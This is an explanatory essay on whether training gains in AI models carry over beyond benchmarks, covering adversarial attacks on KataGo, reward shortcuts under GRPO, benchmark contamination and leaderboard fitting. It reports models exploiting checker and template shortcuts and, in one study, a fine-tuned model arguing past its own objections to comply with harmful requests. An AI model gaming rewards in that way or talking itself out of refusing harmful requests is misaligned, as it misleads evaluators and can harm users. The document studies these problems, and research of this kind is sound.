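Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to answer, but each defence worked mainly against the versions used in its training. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough for a large improvement. One possible reason is that "go to the coin", once running right sometimes fails, is easier for a network to learn than a general test for whether a ring of stones is safe.

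Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of KataGo's weakness, because playing an opponent with the same tendencies does little to make the program explore. They infer this mostly by ruling out the type of network as the cause, and they did not train a comparable program without self-play. The attacks also measure only worst-case performance. KataGo remains far stronger than people who play normally, and finding its weakness required a program that could play against it and query its network many thousands of times.

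### When the choice of levels distorts beliefs

A curriculum determines which levels an agent practises. Many curricula favour levels where the agent has the most to learn, much as hard-example selection favours examples near a classifier's decision boundary. This speeds up learning, but it can also give the agent false beliefs about how often things happen in the game.

For example, suppose every level has two doors and hides a prize behind one of them. The prize is on the left in 70% of levels, and the agent can't see which door hides it. An agent does best by always opening the door on the left. It then fails on the other 30% of levels, so the curriculum picks each of those four times as often as each of the rest. The prize is now on the right in 12 out of every 19 training levels, or 63%. The agent learns to open the door on the right, which succeeds 63% of the time in training but 30%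 of the time in the real game.

This is the same reweighting that a data filter performs. If h is a hidden fact about the level, such as the location of the prize, then:

**belief about h in training ∝ w(h) × natural probability of h given what the agent has seen**

Here w(h) is how strongly the curriculum favours levels with the hidden fact h. If the curriculum chooses levels only by what the agent can see, such as the layout of the walls, w is the same for every h and cancels out. The curriculum can therefore favour harder layouts without distorting the agent's beliefs, but choosing levels by hidden facts does distort them.

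Minqi Jiang and colleagues proposed a correction in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022). Their method lets the curriculum choose the levels, but as the agent plays, it redraws the hidden facts from their natural probabilities given what the agent has seen. It then uses the redrawn facts to compute the outcome of each action. In the example, the agent would practise on the chosen layouts, but the prize would still be behind the left door 70% of the time.

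To apply the correction, a developer needs a simulator that can restart from any point and knowledge of the natural probabilities. A game's designer usually has both. Nobody has a reliable list of the hidden facts for the requests that people send to a language model, let alone their frequencies.

### One training step with an automatic checker

Language models can learn by reinforcement on any task for which a program can check the answer, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution. Suppose the task is a question about where a character in a story will look for her keys. One training step goes as follows:

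1. **Attempt.** The model writes eight answers to the same question, each with its reasoning. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. **Score.** The checker gives each attempt a reward. In Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, an attempt earned 0.1 for following the required layout and another 1 if the final answer was right.
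3. **Compare.** The training program subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. **Update.** The program makes every token in the above-average attempts more probable and every token in the below-average ones less probable.

If three attempts are right, four are wrong and one ignores the layout, the rewards add up to 3.7 and average 0.46. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.64, each wrong one −0.36 and the badly laid-out one −0.46. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares attempts at the same question in this way. Sarangi and Salam used a similar method that compares attempts across a batch of questions.

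The advantage does not depend on how the model arrived at its answer. In one of the three correct attempts, the model might work out what the character saw, while in the other two it just names the last place mentioned in the story. All three attempts get an advantage of 0.64, so training strengthens the shortcut twice.

The effect of many such steps depends on how often each strategy succeeds:

**push on a strategy = its share of attempts × (its success rate − average success rate)**

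Suppose the model uses the shortcut in 60% of its attempts and careful reasoning in the other 40%. On the training stories, the shortcut is right 80% of the time, while careful reasoning is right 70% of the time because the model makes mistakes. The average is 76%, so training pushes the model towards the shortcut (0.6 × 0.04 = +0.024) and away from careful reasoning (0.4 × (−0.06) = −0.024). The model will increasingly use the shortcut, even if the shortcut would be right only 20% of the time on other stories. If developers are modelling their training tasks on benchmarks, as the researcher Ilya Sutskever has suggested, the strategies that succeed in training will include any that work only on those benchmarks.

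The step also affects which questions the model learns from. When all eight attempts at a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. This happens about two times out of three for a question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from questions it can sometimes answer, and this set of questions changes as it improves.

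### Theory of mind

Sarangi and Salam studied whether this kind of training could teach a small model theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, and three existing tests. HiToM has stories built from templates, in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories designed to be difficult for language models. They took 900 training examples from each test and trained seven versions of the model, one for every combination of the three tests.

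They held back another test, OpenToM, and a set of FANToM questions that ask for a list of people instead of a choice between two answers. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (held back) | FANToM lists (held back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
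| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model improved greatly on new questions from the tests it had trained on. But on OpenToM, all seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, close to the untrained model. The FANToM lists are especially strong evidence because they use the same conversations as the other FANToM questions, so a model that had learned to track who knew what should have been able to use that information in a list.

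Some of the large gain on FANToM may have been easy to get. The untrained model chose correctly between two possible answers only 27% of the time, so it was making a systematic mistake. Reversing its answers would have scored 73%.

The results on HiToM suggest that the model had found a shortcut. The test has four orders of difficulty. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks an object is, and a fourth-order question asks where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks it is. Sarangi and Salam trained separate models on different orders:

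| Orders in training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

Before training, the model scored highest on the easiest questions. After training on questions with one to three layers of belief, it scored highest on questions with four, which it had not been trained on. Training only on four-layer questions nearly halved the score on one-layer questions. This suggests the trained models were not reasoning through the layers, since someone who could do that for four layers would find one layer easier.

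Sarangi and Salam think the model exploited patterns in the story templates, but they did not identify which. One possibility is that it learned to name the place where the object started. When a question involves more people, the last moment they were all in the room comes earlier in the story, so this answer may be right more often on higher-order questions. If so, the jump to 94.2% would be a result of how the templates were built, even though it looks like generalisation to harder problems.

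The study covers one model, trained on at most a few thousand examples, and reports no repeated runs. It shows that large gains on three tests need not carry over to a fourth, but it does not show that reinforcement learning could never teach the skill. The researchers chose which saved copy of each model to evaluate by its score on the tests used in training, which would favour copies that had specialised. But scores on the other tests stayed flat throughout training, so a different choice would probably not have changed the conclusion.

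### Chest X-rays from another hospital

*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in medicine, where the difference between datasets is a practical concern. The researchers trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that already had medical training, to list the conditions visible in a chest X-ray. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 example answers written by Google's Gemini 2.5, with reasoning in a style that radiologists had helped to develop. They then used GRPO on 1,000 more images to produce the final model, ChexReason.

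The reward was the number of conditions that the model's list and the recorded labels had in common, divided by the number of different conditions across the two lists. If the record has two conditions and the model names one of them plus a wrong one, the reward is one third. The researchers also tried a reward with extra penalties for wrongly naming common labels and for giving the same answer repeatedly. Both rewards led to almost identical scores.

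Berger and colleagues tested the models on two sets of X-rays. One, CheXpert, comes from Stanford Hospital and uses the same 14 labels as the training data. The other comes from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which labelled its images by a different method. They also tested Nvidia's NV-Reason, which had much more training on CheXpert's labels. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model finds most cases of each condition without many false alarms.

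ChexReason's score fell 30%, from 0.346 on CheXpert to 0.243 on the NIH images. NV-Reason's fell 61%, from 0.755 to 0.297. The supervised version of MedGemma, before GRPO, improved from 0.282 to 0.299. Berger and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fitted the models to CheXpert's way of labelling, and that careful supervised fine-tuning may be better for hospitals.

The drops of 30% and 61% are weaker evidence for this than they seem. MedGemma fell by 33% before any of this training, so ChexReason's drop is no larger than that of the model it started from. The two averages also cover different conditions, because the NIH test includes only nine of the 14 labels. The middle column below averages the paper's CheXpert scores over those nine:

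| Model | CheXpert, 14 labels | CheXpert, nine shared labels | NIH, nine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.297 |
| MedGemma, before training | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| MedGemma, supervised | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| ChexReason | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |

On the labels that CheXpert and the NIH test share, ChexReason drops by 11%, while NV-Reason still drops by 57%. Most of ChexReason's gain from GRPO on CheXpert came from labels that the NIH test does not include. Lung opacity alone, where the score rose from 0.161 to 0.743, accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

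Comparing scores within the NIH column avoids both problems, and the result does count against reinforcement learning. GRPO lowered the score on the same images and labels from 0.299 to 0.243, which cancelled the benefit of the supervised stage. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test has only 488 images, some conditions are rare, and Berger and colleagues give no margins of error.

Nvidia built NV-Reason from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model that scored 0.062 on the NIH images. After supervised and reinforcement learning, NV-Reason did as well on those images as any other model in the study. The improvement carried over to another hospital, but much less than the CheXpert score would suggest.

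### Evidence that reinforcement learning transfers

Other research has found that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tianzhe Chu and colleagues concluded this from experiments with synthetic tasks in their 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Maggie Huan and colleagues reported a similar pattern for training in mathematics. Sarangi and Salam cite Logic-RL, a project in which RL on artificial logic puzzles improved results on mathematics benchmarks. Berger and colleagues cite Med-R1, which reported better generalisation across eight kinds of medical imaging.

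Supervised fine-tuning can transfer too, according to Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained models to imitate long worked solutions to mathematics problems, including false starts and checks, and tested them in other fields. They found that transfer depended on the length of training, the quality of the data and the strength of the model.

**Length of training.** In their main experiments, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model with no previous fine-tuning, on about 20,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in other fields and had become worse at following instructions, which matches what Huan and colleagues had found. When training continued for eight passes, scores in several other fields fell at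 first, then recovered and ended above the starting point. The model's answers became very long as the scores fell and shorter again as they recovered.

Repeating a small set of solutions worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number of updates and examples per update, a model trained for eight passes on 2,500 solutions scored 59.9% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for a single pass on 20,000. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating pretraining text did damage, but this does not seem to apply at this scale. Ren and colleagues saw clear overfitting only when they doubled both the number of passes and the learning rate, and kept the learning rate constant.

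**Quality of the data.** The team also trained the model on three other datasets. The table compares the results with those for the full solutions and with the model's scores before any of this training:

| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
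| Mathematics, final solution only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human solutions answered the same problems but were often short or missing steps. Training on them lowered every score in the table and nearly halved the code score. A researcher who used only this dataset might have concluded that fine-tuning on mathematics does not transfer.

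Countdown is a simple arithmetic game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 29 from 3, 7 and 8 (3 × 7 + 8). The training data from the game contain almost no mathematical knowledge, but they show a model trying combinations, noticing that they fail and going back. Training on these data improved the model's scores in mathematics, code and science more than training on the final solutions to real mathematics problems did. Ren and colleagues infer that the model had learned a way of working that is useful in other fields.

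This is good evidence that narrow tasks can teach something general, although the game was not the only source of what the model learned. A stronger model wrote the worked solutions, so the smaller model could learn the stronger model's habits of reasoning from them. It could not have learned these from the game's rules and a checker alone. The smaller model also became slightly worse at following instructions.

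**Strength of the model.** When four sizes of Qwen3 were trained on the same mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter model gained most, those with 8 and 4 billion gained less, and the one with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse on every test. The smallest model kept writing long answers, which suggests that it had copied the style of careful reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Size was not the only factor, since InternLM2.5, an older model with 20 billion parameters, hardly improved in mathematics after training on Countdown, rising from 53.7% to 54.5%.

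The theory-of-mind and X-ray studies may have found poor transfer partly because their models were weak, with between 3 and 7 billion parameters. But neither study tested larger models, and both also differ from Ren and colleagues' work in their task and training method.

In one direct comparison, Ren and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems for the same number of updates, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Supervised fine-tuning did better on all five tests of mathematics and other reasoning. But the comparison did not match total computation, and the supervised model could imitate a stronger model's solutions, while the model trained with GRPO had only its own attempts to learn from. Neither this comparison nor the experiments behind the opposite claim show which method is better in general.

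After training on full mathematical reasoning, the models also complied with harmful requests much more often, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Training on the final solutions alone had a much smaller effect. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on full reasoning argued past its own objections in 67.3% of its responses to such requests, for instance by deciding that the answer was for educational purposes. The figure was 31.0% after training on final solutions and 6.3% before either kind of training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist when it met an obstacle, and that it treated its own objections as obstacles too.

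## Whether test gains carry over to open-ended work

Most of the evidence so far compares one test with another, but people who use a model for their own work need to know whether that work improves when test scores do. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested a reason why it often might not.

### Sutskever's hypothesis

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he found it hard to explain how models could do so well on difficult evaluations while their economic impact lagged so far behind. His example was a model that tries to fix a bug and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model's next fix brings back the first.

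Sutskever suggested that the choice of training tasks is partly responsible. AI companies have teams that build tasks for reinforcement learning, and because they want good scores when a model comes out, they take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to. If models also generalise poorly, training on these tasks will raise scores without helping much elsewhere. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel expected a student who did well after only 100 hours to have the better career.

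This is a conjecture. Sutskever gave no measurements and relied partly on what he had heard about other companies. He also suggested that reinforcement learning may instead make models too single-minded. He said that in pretraining, unlike in reinforcement learning, developers need not choose data because they use all of it. That contrast is too simple, since developers often choose pretraining text by its effect on benchmarks.

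The hypothesis predicts that gains will shrink as a test becomes less like the ones developers had in mind. They should be largest on the same questions, smaller on new questions from the same source or on another test of the same skill, and smallest in real work. Differences between models should also shrink once every model has had the same practice. A gap between scores and usefulness would not by itself confirm the hypothesis, because faulty tests, missing information or slow human review could also produce one.

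Checking training tasks for contamination does not rule out what Sutskever described. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) compares each of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find matching text, near-duplicates and tasks that amount to the same problem. A developer could still imitate a benchmark's format and scoring without copying any of its items, and the resulting tasks could pass this check.

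### The same questions in another format

The nearest test changes only the form of the questions. Tülu 3's accuracy fell by 14% when researchers restyled reasoning questions to resemble its fact-extraction exercises. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) looked for effects of format across 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

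They divided the models at November 2023. Around then, developers began to report adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choosing their mixture of text by its benchmark results. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers fitted this formula:

**accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N**

C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage in accuracy at the same amount of computation. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU's exam questions and 19 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

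The researchers then changed the format. MMLU lists four answers and asks the model to pick one. The usual versions of the ARC science questions and HellaSwag never show the model a list. Instead, the tester measures how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question. This is called a cloze format. The table shows the size of the gap between newer and older models in percentage points:

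| Test | Cloze format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 |

None of the gaps in the cloze column is statistically significant. The newer models were probably better at multiple-choice questions. Memorising MMLU items alone would not explain why they gained an advantage on ARC and HellaSwag when those tests became multiple choice, and knowing more facts would not explain why they lost their advantage on MMLU when the answer options were removed.

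### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think it would be futile to forbid developers from preparing models for a type of test, so they propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing them. For the multiple-choice tests, they fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The models went through each dataset three times.

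If two models score 60% and 45%, but both score 65% after the same practice, the original gap was probably due to preparation. If they score 70% and 55% instead, it was not. The results for the 56 models resembled the first case. The newer models' advantage fell to half a percentage point on both MMLU and GSM8K, mainly because the older models improved so much. Some of the older models rose from chance level to clearly above it.

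The researchers checked the method by creating an artificial advantage using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the practice data. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the advantage of the newer models. The researchers then trained both the copies and the originals further on practice data, and the difference fell to 0.6 points on both tests.

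This is good evidence that preparation accounted for much of the apparent progress. But 600,000 worked problems teach both mathematics and the format of a test, so the result does not show that the newer models lacked real mathematical ability. The older models may have learned late what the newer ones had learned during pretraining. The study also predates most of the reinforcement learning that Sutskever had in mind, although the researchers found the same pattern in 36 other models that developers had already fine-tuned.

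Testers usually cannot retrain current commercial models freely, so equal practice is harder to arrange for them. Equal practice also requires many practice tasks with known answers, which open-ended work lacks. The method can therefore make benchmark comparisons fairer without showing which model is more useful.

### New questions from the same source

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers and journalists follow closely. Users can ask whatever they like, so the ranking might seem hard to overfit to.

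However, the prompts have a distinctive distribution. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that many users are developers, who like puzzles and mathematics problems, and that the site limits the length of prompts. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The researchers also found that 7.3% of the prompts they saw in December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

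To measure how much a developer could gain from this data, the team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy received the same amount of training, but the share of its examples that came from the Arena was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from datasets for following instructions, other languages, mathematics and code. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A win rate of 50% means the two models performed equally well.

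| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. The first column of scores shows that training on one sample of prompts improves performance on another sample from the same source, although near-duplicates may have contributed. But MMLU is a poor test of whether the gains are specific to the Arena, because it measures exam knowledge, and a model could learn to answer people's questions better in general without learning more facts. Testing the model on prompts from another chat service would have been more informative.

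Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They also found that developers can fit their models to the ranking without training on its data. Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants had scores that differed only by chance, the best score would typically be about two standard deviations above the average. Reporting only that score would make the model look better than it is.

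### A second coding benchmark

Controlled experiments have found that gains on one test shrink on another test of the same skill whose tasks come from different people or places. For example, NV-Reason's improvement on X-rays carried over only partly to a second hospital, and BETR's filter for ten core tests did worse than a general quality filter on 39 others. Software offers a less controlled comparison, because developers moved from one leading benchmark to another within a year.

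SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it was before someone fixed it. It passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

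OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems, which its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. One test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

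Unlike faults of this kind, contamination makes models look better than they are. OpenAI checked for it by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and in its reasoning the model mentioned that parameter and the later software version that introduced it.

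OpenAI counted 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, assuming the rest are sound. The research organisation Epoch AI had put the share at 5% to 10%. On OpenAI's count, a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, so progress was not confined to the older set of problems. But developers were now trying to raise their scores on the new benchmark too, so the rise could reflect better programming in general, training on similar tasks, or both.

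A later audit makes the rise still harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. This is partly because some tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, which engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. Models may also have guessed unstated requirements or known the original fix. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

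### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A fix can also pass sound tests and still be unsuitable for the project. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how often this happens. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it into the main version.

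METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all at the time, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

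After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still, on average, 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. METR's figures imply that the five models passed the automated tests a little under 60% of the time. The maintainers would have accepted about 23% of the models' attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were therefore not good enough to merge.

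Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem, so the automated tests had missed real errors. The results were similar when METR counted any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

The benchmark's scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, as they should have if developers were fitting their models to the benchmark, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. There is also some evidence against this explanation, because the main change between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not reward.

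METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The human fixes had already gone through review, whereas each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The comparison favoured the models in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that changes include tests. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the gap may be different for newer models.

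### From writing code to releasing software

If people have to check everything a model writes, faster coding may produce only a little more software, however good the code is. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

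The developers used autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the person; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three. The number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, or finished versions for others to use, by 30%.

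Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat overstates the loss. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the paper, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. The 30% should therefore be compared with the 140% increase in commits from the other two tools. Even so, most of the gain does not carry through to releases. Interactive agents alone increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

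Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and extra output is a poor substitute for effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If the two have equal importance, a single stage works like this:

**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)**

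Code, human effort and output all start at 1. If the amount of code doubles while effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With ten times the original amount of code, output is 26% above where it started, and adding more code beyond that raises it very little. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling under any weights as long as some human effort is necessary.

The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit if much of the extra code were poor. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, through measures such as downloads and ratings. They found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the total use of new apps during the apps' first three months. A growing share of apps failed to attract even a modest audience. This could be because the additional apps are worse or because people take time to discover them.

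None of this is strong evidence of overfitting, because a tool that only let people type faster could produce the same fall from commits to releases. METR's study is more informative about the models, because its maintainers looked at the code and often found problems.

### Two unpublished research questions

AI agents have beaten experts at research tasks that produce a single number, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that don't produce such a number. The team found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built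 for.

For each paper, Kirgis and colleagues gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing time for experiments and web access. It could ask other AI systems to review its drafts. The original authors then reviewed the finished paper as if it were a conference submission. The findings were unpublished, so the agent could not have learned them in training or looked them up.

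The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents began with ideas similar to the authors' own, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would work. One of the authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

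Although the authors had spent months on the same questions, lack of time does not explain the result, because the agents made their main decisions early and left more than half of their credit unspent. The AI reviewers also raised many of the objections the authors later made, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the research.

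Sutskever's hypothesis would predict this behaviour in an agent that had practised mainly on tasks with a definite score. Such an agent might be good at carrying out a plan but poor at judging whether it was worthwhile. But Kirgis and colleagues did not examine how the model was trained, and open-ended research may simply be harder. They also had no human baseline from people given the same questions and the same six days.

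The sample is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But when the team repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

### Missing context and slow adoption

People who work on a software project know things that never appear in a bug report, such as which old interfaces they have to preserve. OpenAI notes that many problem descriptions came from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. A benchmark item includes only part of that exchange, so a model can fail because it lacks information that a colleague would have.

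METR suspects that better instructions would solve many of the problems its maintainers found. If so, the gap should shrink when a model can read the project's conventions and respond to comments, even if its training stays the same. METR did not test this. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study received many comments but used them badly, which suggests that feedback is not always enough. However, the comments came from AI reviewers that listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and a human supervisor might have told the agents which faults to address first.

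Slow adoption could explain part of the puzzle Sutskever started with, since a tool has little economic effect until many people use it. In software, though, adoption has been fast. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 129,134 projects on GitHub and estimated that 16% to 23% had adopted coding agents, which had become a distinct kind of tool only in the first half of 2025. Slow adoption also cannot explain the results of METR, Demirer or Kirgis and their colleagues, because all three studies examined work where people were already using the tools.

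### Progress on unfamiliar tasks

Models have made rapid progress on some tasks designed to be unfamiliar, which would be surprising if they could do only what developers had trained them to do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model.

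Both figures measure performance on games that the foundation does not publish, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, which supports the view that poor results can reflect missing context.

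The rise is clearly evidence against a fixed limit on what such models can learn, but it is weaker evidence that the gains came from training on unrelated tasks. Six months was long enough for developers to build similar games and train on them, and Sutskever's hypothesis predicts rapid improvement once a benchmark becomes an important target. The first scores on a new benchmark are better evidence of transfer, because developers have had no time to respond to it. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores were close to zero, although a difficult test or an unsuitable harness could also have kept them low.

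New mathematical results are harder to explain in this way, since nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many contain proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), the manuscripts include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, for one special class of objects. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to check them.

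If most of the proofs are correct, the model can solve problems well beyond its training examples. But mathematics has an exact standard of success that a computer can often check, so a model could transfer what it learned from problems with checkable answers to new problems of the same kind. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such standard and had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question. Both authors found that the agents had chosen evidence that did not support their conclusions.
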